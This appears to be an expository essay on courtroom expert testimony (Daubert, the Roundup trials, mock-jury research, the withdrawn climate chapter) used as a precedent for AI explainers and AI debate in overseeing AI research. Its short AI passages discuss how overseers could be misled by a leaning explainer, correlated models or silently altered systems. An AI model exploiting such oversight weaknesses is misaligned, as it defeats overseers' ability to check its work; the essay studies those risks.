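# Expert witnesses in court as a precedent for opposing or neutral AI explainers

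## Why courts need experts they cannot check

An expert witness is a person whom a court allows to give an opinion on a subject that the judge and jurors do not know well. Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, but a doctor testifying as an expert may say what caused an illness, and an engineer may say why a bridge fell. The judge or jurors then decide whether to believe the expert as lay decision-makers, people who must settle a technical question without the training to check the answer. People who oversee research done by AI systems face much the same difficulty when they have only an AI system's explanation of it to go on.

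Learned Hand, who later became one of the best-known American judges, described the problem in a 1901 law review article. When two experts contradict each other, the jurors must choose between statements based on experience they do not share. Yet Hand wrote that the court needs an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task".

Hand thought courts could use expert knowledge in other ways, as they had in earlier times. They had either picked jurors who already knew the trade in question or called in skilled people, whose advice the court was free to follow or ignore. Calling experts as witnesses before a lay jury came later, and Hand considered it an anomaly that history could explain but not justify.

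Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that the paradox applies to judges as well as jurors. Few judges have a scientific education. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a study by Christa Laser which found that only 7.35% of US federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. Hans and Saks still see considerable advantages in generalist judges and ordinary juries. Legislators and government review panels often have prior commitments or face pressure from lobbyists, whereas courts try to remove any judge or juror who has a stake in the result, so lay decision-makers in court are usually neutral even though they lack the relevant knowledge.

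Jurors may not always need to understand much of the science. Hans retells a trade secrets case, described by the sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. Lempert thought that all but one of them leaned towards a sensible verdict anyway, because a fair outcome did not depend on following the chemistry as a chemist would. This limits Hand's argument, but it doesn't help when the dispute is about the science itself.

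### The Roundup trials

Roundup is a weedkiller that the American company Monsanto introduced in 1974, with glyphosate as its active ingredient. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and took on a growing number of lawsuits from people who had used Roundup and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Public bodies disagree about the risk. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people who use it as directed. Bayer has faced about 200,000 claims, of which only a couple of dozen have reached jurors, according to *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer caused cancer* (Lieb, 2026).

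Those juries heard rival scientists and reached different verdicts. One in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion, and one in Missouri awarded John Durnell $1.25 million. In October 2026 another Missouri jury heard a prominent oncologist testify that Roundup had caused three women's cancers and that one of the women had no other risk factor, according to Law360's *Roundup Is The Cancer Culprit For 3 Plaintiffs, Jury Hears*. Bayer won the case. In an earlier trial, a California jury found that Roundup had more likely than not caused Edwin Hardeman's lymphoma. The presiding judge later wrote that there was "credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate".

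These juries were not all answering the same question, so the split does not prove that some of them were wrong. The plaintiffs had used the product in different ways and had different medical histories. The legal claims also changed. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Bayer could not face state lawsuits for failing to warn of cancer, since federal regulators do not require such a warning, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* (2026). The three women in Missouri therefore had to argue defective design, negligence and fraud.

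Not every jury heard the same science. In March 2024, Bayer won a trial in Pennsylvania against the plaintiff Carl Kline. Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* describes the verdict as the first to follow court rulings on which scientific and regulatory conclusions Philadelphia jurors could hear. Country Guide's *Bayer notches more wins in Roundup weedkiller cancer trials* reports the complaint by Kline's lawyer that the jurors never heard the World Health Organization agency's finding.

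The question of whether glyphosate causes lymphoma has one answer, but nobody can tell from the verdicts what it is. Most of the remaining cases will probably end without an answer, because in November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion.

Trials like these are also a skewed sample of disputes. Hans and Saks observe that most lawsuits settle, and the clear ones settle most easily, so judges and juries get the cases with the murkiest evidence.

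### Who chooses, pays, instructs and questions the expert

In a jury trial, the judge rules on the law, decides what evidence the jurors may hear, and tells them what legal test to apply. The jurors decide what happened and apply the test. Without a jury, the judge does both jobs. American courts still use juries widely in lawsuits over money, while English and Australian judges decide most such cases alone.

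All three are common-law countries, where the two sides find the evidence, bring the witnesses and do most of the questioning, while the judge acts largely as an umpire. In civil-law countries such as Germany and France, a judge leads the inquiry and usually appoints the expert, and there is no jury in ordinary lawsuits between private parties.

One side hires and pays a **party-retained expert**. Its lawyers can consult several experts and call only the one whose opinion helps. They also frame the question and supply the documents. At trial they question the expert first, and then the opposing lawyers cross-examine the expert to try to expose gaps and errors. The expert swears to tell the truth, like any other witness. Saks (2023) counts the oath among the law's tools for reducing the risk of misleading testimony, but doubts that jurors can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones by how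 believable they seem, calling reliance on credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

A **court-appointed expert** owes no duty to either side. The judge chooses the expert, sometimes from names the parties suggest, and sets the question the expert will answer. The parties generally still pay the expert, and in American federal lawsuits between private parties, the judge decides each party's share. The judge and the lawyers for both sides may question the expert. American courts can appoint such experts but do so only occasionally.

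**Gatekeeping** is a judge's decision about whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Usually, one side has still chosen, paid and instructed the expert. The lawyers argue the point in writing or question the expert at a hearing without the jury, and the judge can ask questions too. The Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision requires federal judges to make this decision for scientific testimony. Oddly, this means that a judge without scientific training screens the science for jurors who also lack it.

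### The novice and the two experts

Dillon (2018) argues in *Expertise on Trial* that much of the legal writing on this subject sets an impossible standard by expecting each judge or juror to have real expertise in every science that comes to court. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) expects less of a novice who hears two self-described experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the field, or none firm enough to use, and will not have time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one of them more than the other.

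A scientist who doubts a colleague can check the colleague's claims against her own knowledge, but a novice doesn't know enough to do this with an expert. The novice is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses describe a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

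1. The arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts with one side or the other.
3. Other experts' appraisals of the two, including the credentials they hold.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to jurors because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only someone in the field can judge. A juror can seldom tell whether a toxicologist's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can still compare experts indirectly. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered, a novice who cannot judge the answers may reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. The sign is weak because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look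 better informed than they are, and lawyers will pay for witnesses who present well.

Counting heads is riskier still, and here Goldman's case is mathematical. Let H be some hypothesis, and suppose that expert X believes it. The weight of that fact for the novice is a ratio: the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe H if it were false. If those chances are, say, 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a novice who started at even odds should move to 80% confidence. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The ratio for the two together is:

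P(X believes H, if H is true) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true)

divided by

P(X believes H, if H is false) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, Y's terms multiply the ratio by another 4, to 16, and the novice should be about 94% confident. But if Y believes whatever X believes, both of Y's terms equal 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. So the novice needs some reason to think that Y might have caught X's mistake. A hundred experts who learned their opinion from the same teacher may add little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

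Credentials have a similar weakness, since in Goldman's view they show that established members of a field found the candidate in basic agreement with them. Hans and Saks note a further problem in court, where both sides can hire experts with equally impressive credentials.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps a novice compare two experts when only one has something to gain. Often both do, and sometimes a whole field shares a bias, which an outsider will struggle to detect.

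Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an expert can judge some claims today, but anyone can check them later. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street that day will know. Even a novice who knows no astronomy can see that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. A juror in a civil trial, however, has no chance to look up the rival witnesses' track records, as Goldman says.

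None of the items on the list would have helped a Roundup juror much. The arguments concerned cancer studies that specialists dispute. The most prominent outside bodies disagreed with each other, and according to the lawyer, the jury in Kline's trial did not hear from one of them. Both sides could afford experts with strong credentials, and both paid them. Even a diligent juror would have found it hard to judge how often an expert had been right in the past, because a claim about what caused one person's lymphoma is not confirmed or refuted on a known date, as a prediction of an eclipse is.

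### When the expert is an AI system

A person who oversees AI-produced research can end up in a juror's position. An AI system produces a proof, a data analysis or a large program that the overseer cannot check unaided, so the overseer relies on an AI explainer, which is an AI system that tells a person what a piece of technical work shows and whether to accept it. The explainer may be the same system that did the work.

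The overseer could listen to a single AI explainer. This is like a hearing with one court-appointed expert only if the system doesn't lean towards one answer, and the overseer may have no way to tell whether it does. Alternatively, two AI systems could argue for opposing answers in front of the overseer. AI researchers call this debate, and it resembles a trial in which each party hires its own expert. Or the overseer could hear only explanations that have passed a reliability test. This is gatekeeping, and it raises the question of who is competent to set the test.

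Goldman's five kinds of evidence would not all apply equally well to AI systems. Agreement between them looks like weaker evidence than agreement between people, because two copies of one model, or two models with much the same training, may be close to the guru and the disciple, and would then share their mistakes. Interests are harder to judge, since an AI system draws no fee and any leanings it has come from its training. Track records should be much easier to get, because a tester can ask an AI system thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it, which no court could do with a toxicologist. It is unclear, though, whether a good score on questions that people can already check is strong evidence of accuracy on the ones they cannot.

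## The Daubert rule: lay judges deciding which experts are heard

American judges have screened scientific testimony for about a century, and for most of that time they did not have to assess the science themselves. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear about an early lie detector test, which measured changes in his blood pressure. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused because the test had not yet gained general acceptance among specialists. Many other courts later adopted general acceptance as their standard for scientific evidence.

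A judge who knows no science can apply Frye, because it only requires finding out what specialists think of a method. But the test excludes a sound new method until other scientists accept it, and admits a poor one if everyone who practises it believes in it. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, did not mention general acceptance, and judges disagreed about whether Frye still applied in federal courts.

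### The Bendectin case

The question reached the Supreme Court through a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug Merrell Dow sold for morning sickness. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects, and their families blamed the drug, which both mothers had taken while pregnant. The Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) describes each side's evidence. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families had eight experts, who relied on experiments with animals and animal cells, on chemical similarities between Bendectin and substances known to cause birth defects, and on new calculations from the published studies' data. One of the eight ran the section of California's health department that investigates the causes of birth defects,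 so a judge could hardly reject them all for weak credentials.

The trial judge ruled for the company without a trial. The appeals court agreed, partly because nobody had published or peer-reviewed the new calculations.

In June 1993 all nine justices held that the 1975 rules had replaced Frye. Seven of them, in an opinion by Harry Blackmun, also held that federal judges must decide whether scientific testimony bears on the case and whether its reasoning and methods are reliable. Blackmun suggested several factors for judges to consider.

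1. Whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has. If Bendectin deforms limbs, for instance, babies whose mothers took it should have more limb defects than other babies.
2. Whether the work has been through peer review, meaning criticism by other scientists before publication.
3. The known or potential error rate, such as how often a voice analyst matches a recording to the wrong speaker.
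4. Whether there are standards for carrying out the technique, and whether people keep to them.
5. General acceptance, which survived from Frye as one consideration among several.

Lawyers often count four factors, treating error rates and standards as one. A judge may admit testimony that fails some of these factors, because the justices did not intend them as a checklist.

The justices also did not expect judges to catch every weak expert. For shaky but admissible testimony, they relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence, and careful instructions to the jury on the burden of proof. Psychologists have since used mock trials to test whether these safeguards work on jurors.

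Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, dissented from the part of the opinion that gave this guidance. Blackmun had treated falsifiability as a mark of science, meaning that evidence could in principle show a theory to be wrong. Rehnquist wrote that he did not know what this meant and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't either. He did not think the rules gave judges the authority to become amateur scientists.

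Berger (2011) points out in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* that the justices never decided whether the families' eight experts passed the new test. They sent the case back to the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), its judges remarked that they were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses they had to assess. They excluded the experts again, noting that none had based their testimony on research done independently of the lawsuit.

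Part of the court's reasoning was arithmetic. The law required the families to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the defects. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 babies have a limb defect without the drug and 15 have one with it. The drug then accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any one exposed child's defect is only a third. If the drug multiplies the risk by r, that chance is (r − 1)/r, which is more than half only when r is greater than 2. The court therefore wanted evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk, and none of the families' epidemiologists claimed that it had. A judge can follow this calculation without scientific training, but it is much harder to decide whether the studies used to estimate r were any good.

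### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

Two later cases expanded the judge's role. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his illness partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the equipment he repaired. His experts relied in part on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with very large doses of PCBs. The trial judge excluded the experts, an appeals court reversed, and in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge.

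Blackmun had told judges to examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone. In Joiner, the justices said that methods and conclusions are not entirely separate, and that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too wide. Lawyers disagreed about how far this went, and according to *Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (1999), some maintained that conclusions were still outside the judge's role.

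The justices also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only if the trial judge had abused their discretion, so two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same expert and both decisions can survive an appeal.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) arose after a minivan's tyre burst and a passenger died. The family's expert examined the tyre by eye and by touch, and concluded that it was defective because he saw too few signs that the owner had misused it. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. It held that judges must screen engineers and other experts who rely on experience, as well as scientists, but may choose which Daubert factors to apply.

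In 2000 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules wrote reliability requirements into Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. Many judges then failed to apply them, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024), written by the committee's reporter. Some judges left it to the jury to decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied a method properly. They could find support in Blackmun's opinion, which is lenient in some places and strict in others.

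The committee responded with an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that four things are more likely than not true (a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence): the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts, its methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. If a judge thought there was a 30% chance that an expert had enough data, the lenient practice still allowed the judge to let the jury hear the expert, so long as a reasonable juror might be persuaded. Under the amended rule, the judge must exclude that expert if the other side objects.

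The committee also wanted to stop experts from sounding more certain than their methods allow. Capra had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases, and drafted an explicit ban. The Justice Department opposed it, and some members feared that lawyers would argue over every use of words like "definitely". As a compromise, the amended rule requires the judge to check that the opinion stays within what the method can support. The committee explained that jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to notice when an opinion goes further, though judges may well lack it too. The committee has also proposed Rule 707, which would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to some evidence produced by machines.

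### Whether judges can apply the test

Rehnquist's suspicion was well founded, at least for state judges. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) interviewed 400 of them by telephone, a random sample designed to be representative, and asked what the Daubert factors meant and how they would apply them. A majority understood peer review and general acceptance, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% sufficiently understood error rates. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that many of the judges surveyed did not realise they lacked understanding.

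The pattern makes sense because peer review and general acceptance both concern what other scientists think, which a judge can look into as an outsider. To use falsifiability or an error rate, a judge has to examine the research itself.

A telephone interview is a hard test, however, because a judge who cannot explain a term on the spot might still use it properly after reading arguments from both sides. Also, some of the judges worked in states that had not adopted Daubert.

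Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, came closer to the task that judges actually face. Judges read about a sexual harassment lawsuit in which the plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist who had run an experiment on how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the experiment. Others read about a version with no control group for comparison, one with a confound (some other difference between the groups that could have produced the result), or one in which the experimenters' own expectations could have influenced the men. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

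None of this changed the judges' rulings. Overall, 17% of the judges said they would admit the testimony, and judges were no more likely to admit the sound experiment than the flawed ones. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal made no difference either, even though it is the factor judges find easy to understand.

Kovera describes this experiment and later ones in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, and takes the result to suggest that at least some judges would admit invalid science. That is true, but more than four in five of the judges would have excluded the psychologist's testimony even when the experiment behind it was sound. They distrusted all the testimony (scepticism) but showed no measurably greater trust in the sound version (sensitivity), so they would protect jurors from bad science mainly by excluding good science as well.

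In a 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera, by contrast, judges were likely to allow testimony from a psychologist who had tested a student's intelligence, whether or not the test was reliable. Perhaps intelligence tests seemed more familiar or more scientific than an experiment on workplace behaviour.

Some evidence from real cases suggests that judges use an expert's field as a shortcut. O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, analysed 575 rulings on disputed experts in federal trial courts. Judges favoured natural scientists and medical experts over social scientists, and this pattern held after the researchers adjusted for other differences among the experts, judges and cases. The shortcut might be sensible if some fields produce more reliable work, but a judge cannot use it to tell whether a particular study has a control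 group.

Surveys of federal judges also suggest that they seldom use the more technical Daubert factors. For *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (2002), Krafka, Dunn and colleagues asked judges in 1991 and 1998 about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. Judges had limited or excluded some of that testimony in 25% of the trials in the first survey and 41% in the second, after Daubert. But they mostly gave traditional reasons. In the 1998 survey, judges who had excluded testimony most often said that it was irrelevant (47%), that the witness was unqualified (42%) or that it would not help the jury (40%). Only 18% objected to unreliable methods, and fewer than 2% mentioned an unfalsifiable theory or an error rate that was unknown or too high.

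So Daubert seems to have made judges stricter without making them much more scientific. This is not always a problem. Excluding a witness who knows nothing about the subject is probably a good decision, and a judge can make it without applying falsifiability. It becomes a problem when qualified experts disagree, as they did over Bendectin.

Scientific training may help. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, scientifically trained judges rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did, while the untrained judges rated the study with the confound more highly. But few judges have much scientific training. In *Scientific Educations Among U.S. Judges*, Laser (2025) found that 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. Laser contacted judges by phone and email because public records mostly don't list what they studied. The figure leaves out what judges have learned since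 college, and a degree in one science may be of little use in a case about another. Laser wants presidents to appoint more judges with scientific training, but acknowledges that this could lead to over-specialisation or give industry too much influence over the courts.

Short courses are a cheaper remedy, but many judges who have studied the rule haven't studied the statistics they need to apply it. *Results from a National Survey of Judges Support New Efforts*, published by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports that about 77% of the judges surveyed had received training on the legal standards for admitting forensic evidence. Only 24.1% had received any in statistical methods.

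More knowledge would not remove every source of error. Hans describes a study in which law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views.

### What the threat of exclusion does before trial

The rule might do some good even if judges apply it badly. A side whose expert is excluded may lose the whole case, as the Bendectin families did. This gives lawyers a reason to hire better experts and to drop weak ones before any judge sees them. If they do, the studies of judges leave out an important benefit of gatekeeping, because they measure how well judges sort the evidence and not how the rule affects the evidence lawyers submit.

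In *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dixon and Gill examined a sample of federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. After Daubert, judges found a larger share of expert evidence unreliable and excluded a larger share, but both shares later fell. According to UPI (2002), Dixon and Gill concluded that plaintiffs and defendants had responded to the stricter standard by submitting more credible evidence.

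Another possible explanation is that lawyers saw challenges succeed and began to bring more weak ones. The share that succeeded would then have fallen even if the experts were no better than before. In a 1999 survey by Krafka and colleagues, 54% of 302 lawyers said they filed more pre-trial motions to exclude the other side's experts because of Daubert. Judges' written opinions are also an incomplete record, since judges make many rulings without writing one.

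The same survey offers some direct support for the idea that lawyers became more careful. Of the lawyers surveyed, 48% said they looked more closely at the credentials of experts they were thinking of hiring. However, 35% said their approach had not changed much, and all these figures are self-reported. In addition, 40% said they had become more involved in preparing their experts' testimony, which might make it more accurate or might just help a partisan expert satisfy a judge.

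The threat can improve the science only if lawyers also know which science is weak. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) gave lawyers the same materials about the harassment case that the judges had read. The quality of the experiment made no difference to the lawyers' plans, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the psychologist. When describing their cross-examination, they rarely mentioned the flaws in her research. They were also as likely to question the design of the sound experiment as the design of the flawed ones.

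Judges depend heavily on lawyers to point out problems with expert evidence. In Krafka and colleagues' 1998 survey, judges raised an undisputed question of admissibility themselves in only 3% of cases. If neither the lawyers nor the judge can recognise a missing control group, lawyers have more reason to look for an expert with an impressive CV than for one who has done sound research.

Daubert did not make experts noticeably less partisan, either. In the later surveys, judges and lawyers rated how often they ran into various problems, from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent). Both groups rated experts who abandon objectivity and argue for the side that hired them as the most frequent problem, at about 3.7 on average. Judges had also rated it the most frequent in the 1991 survey. The threat of exclusion plausibly keeps some of the worst experts out of court, but there is little evidence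 that it improved the rest.

### The Reference Manual and its missing chapter

Faigman's *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* proposes that courts borrow peer review from science to make up for judges' lack of scientific knowledge. For now, the main help federal judges get is a textbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education office of the federal courts, produces it with the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body. The manual's chapters explain how specialists in various fields work and what can go wrong. Neither side in a lawsuit pays or cross-examines its authors, and every judge can read the same explanation.

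The fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025 and was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Radley Horton, who teaches at Columbia University's Climate School, wrote it with Jessica Wentz of the Sabin Center, a climate law centre at Columbia's law school. In more than 80 pages, they covered the greenhouse effect, the data climate researchers use, the qualifications judges should expect of experts, and attribution science, which tries to measure how much human activity has contributed to changes in the climate and their effects. Attribution matters in court because cities and states are suing fossil fuel companies over the costs of climate change.

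On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general, led by John McCuskey of West Virginia, asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter. On 6 February the center's director replied in one sentence that the center had omitted the chapter, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports. The chapter stayed on the National Academies' website for several more months. The National Academy of Sciences removed it after criticism from President Donald Trump and other Republicans, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026). The academy said that questions about how the chapter was developed called for an independent review, and that it would keep the chapter off its website in the meantime.

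The attorneys general argued that the chapter took sides on questions that courts had not yet decided. They objected to statements that humans have "unequivocally" warmed the climate and that human influence is "extremely likely" to be driving ocean warming, because a judge who accepted these would be closer to finding a company liable. They also complained that the authors did not appear to have consulted people who reject mainstream climate science.

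A forensic accountant who often testifies as an expert argues in the National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) that the manual's chapter on climate science would fail Rule 702. The accountant does not call climate science junk and agrees that judges need help with it. But according to the article, the chapter plays down the uncertainty in the computer models that link particular harms to particular companies. Its acknowledgements thank the Sabin Center's director without disclosing that he was also counsel to a law firm suing fossil fuel companies, and one of its peer reviewers had testified for plaintiffs in climate cases. The accountant adds that judges tend to adopt whatever starting point an authoritative source gives them, and that courts have cited the manual more than 1,300 times.

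Wentz and Horton replied in Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) that scientific support for human-caused warming is overwhelming, and that the chapter discussed in detail which findings about detection, attribution and future change are more certain and which less. Outside scientists and judges, along with staff of both publishers, had reviewed it under the same standards as every other chapter. They also argued that it would be unethical to suppress scientific information because some litigants find it inconvenient. Wentz told Bloomberg Government that critics had singled out the chapter simply because it was about climate science, and that removing it would help sceptics claim there was a serious debate over whether humans cause climate change.

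The authors are right about the basic science. Climate scientists do not seriously dispute that humans have warmed the planet, and a manual that treated the question as open would misinform judges. The critics have a stronger case on attribution, because blaming a particular company for a particular city's losses takes many more steps, each with its own uncertainty, and some of the lawsuits depend on those steps. They also have a point about disclosure, since a judge would want to know about a link between an expert and a law firm with a stake in the subject, even if everything the expert wrote was correct. But the critics also had interests at stake. McCuskey called the removal a win for American energy production and for West Virginia, a major coal producer.

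None of this explains why the Federal Judicial Center removed the whole chapter, including the pages on the greenhouse effect. The center identified no errors and gave no reasons. The manual now has a note that the center has omitted the chapter, but Justice Elena Kagan's foreword still lists climate science among the subjects of coming lawsuits. A judge cannot tell from this whether the chapter was unreliable or merely unpopular, and a judge without scientific training has little chance of working it out alone. Without the chapter, judges in climate cases will have to depend more on experts the two sides have hired.

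One shared explainer is efficient, and it can be better than anything a single party would pay for. But a mistake in it can mislead many judges at once, whereas a mistake by one side's expert usually affects one case. The manual's influence also gives powerful litigants a reason to pressure its publishers. Litigants cannot cross-examine the manual, so they look for other ways to fight it, and 22 of the attorneys general also urged Congress to investigate the Federal Judicial Center and perhaps cut off its funding. An AI explainer that many overseers relied on would be open to the same kinds of error and pressure. Changes to it could also be harder to notice than a deleted chapter, since a developer can alter how a system answers without leaving a visible gap.

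The accountant suggests that the next edition should have balanced authorship, disclosed conflicts of interest and independent reviewers. Disclosure would be easy and would give judges something they know how to weigh. Independent review is harder to arrange in a field where lawyers on both sides hire the leading specialists. Balanced authorship could backfire, because giving a fringe view as many pages as a well-established one would leave judges thinking the experts are evenly divided.

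## Mock trials with rival experts and court-appointed experts

The Daubert justices relied on safeguards such as cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from weak science. These safeguards are hard to test in real trials because nobody can repeat a trial with a better or worse expert, so psychologists use mock trials. They recruit students or members of the public as jurors and give them a short trial to read, hear or watch. The jurors all get the same case except for a few details, which the researchers assign at random, so a large difference in verdicts between groups probably comes from those details.

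A good safeguard should make jurors trust bad testimony less without reducing the influence of sound testimony. To test this, researchers vary both the quality of the testimony and whether jurors get the safeguard, which makes four groups. If the safeguard lowers convictions when the testimony is weak but not when it is strong, jurors have become more sensitive to the quality of testimony. If convictions fall equally in both cases, jurors have only become more sceptical. Researchers need to include some sound testimony to tell sensitivity from scepticism.

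In 2012 New Jersey's courts released a long instruction for judges to read to jurors, explaining how memory fails and how police can steer a witness towards a suspect. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people, who watched a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the strong version of the case, the police officer who showed the witness photographs did not know which one was of the suspect. In the weak version, the officer knew, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice immediately afterwards. The instruction more than halved the conviction rate in both versions, but the gap between them stayed at three percentage points.

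Papailiou and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, in which 293 students read about a murder case. Some of them also saw a 24-slide presentation on how to judge an identification, and their verdicts followed the evidence much more closely.

| What the jurors received | Convictions, weak identification | Convictions, strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey experiment: standard instruction | 23% | 26% |
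| New Jersey experiment: new instruction | 9% | 12% |
| Slides experiment: standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Slides experiment: slides | 16% | 55% |

Expert testimony about eyewitness memory more often increases jurors' scepticism than their sensitivity. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, a review of this research, reports that such testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Eight of those studies could also measure sensitivity, and it improved in only two.

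### Rival experts

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot unreliable science. Mock jurors drawn from the public read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some versions had no opposing expert. In the rest, a prosecution expert either gave a standard opposing opinion or specifically addressed the first expert's methods.

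Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution expert appeared, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the prosecution expert discussed methods. If the prosecution expert had made jurors more sensitive to quality, the flawed research would have lost more influence than the sound research. The prosecution expert did not make jurors any better at using the difference in quality, although Hans notes that they did recognise it.

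Distrusting every expert equally hurts whichever side needs its expert more, even though it may sound fair. In this trial, the defence lost the benefit of good science because the prosecution had found an expert who disagreed with it.

According to Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science, the result arose because hearing a second expert made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the first expert's research, and they came to doubt both experts. But lawyers seek out experts who will disagree, and can often find one even when most of the field is on the other side, so disagreement in court is a weaker reason for doubt than disagreement that arises naturally. The problem is greater in AI debate, where the two systems disagree by design and an overseer learns nothing from their disagreement about whether the question is really in dispute.

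Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, looked for ways round this problem in three studies, using a sexual harassment trial, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. Levett thought some changes to the procedure were promising but needed more research. Kovera reports one later success, in a 2015 experiment with Jones. Jurors became more sensitive when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws in a study and why those flaws undermined its conclusions.

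Opposing experts have fared better in experiments with forensic evidence. Eastwood and Caldwell (2015), in *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence*, gave 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which a prosecution expert overstated what a hair comparison could prove. A defence expert successfully explained the limits of this evidence, and more jurors voted to acquit. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts.

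This is good evidence that an opposing expert can correct a mistake. But it does not contradict Levett and Kovera's result, because the hair testimony in the trial was always invalid, so jurors who simply believed all experts less would also have acquitted more often. Ruling this out would require showing that the same defence expert fails to persuade jurors when attacking a sound forensic comparison.

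Hans describes two similar experiments. Mitchell and Garrett found that a defence expert could cancel out the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor for a firm conclusion, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about fingerprint examiners' methods and error rates had less effect. But in a study of firearms evidence by Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, a defence expert weakened the prosecution's case by describing research on the limits of such examinations. Opposing experts can therefore reduce the influence of forensic testimony. This helps when jurors start out trusting the testimony too much, but does harm when the examiner has correctly identified the defendant.

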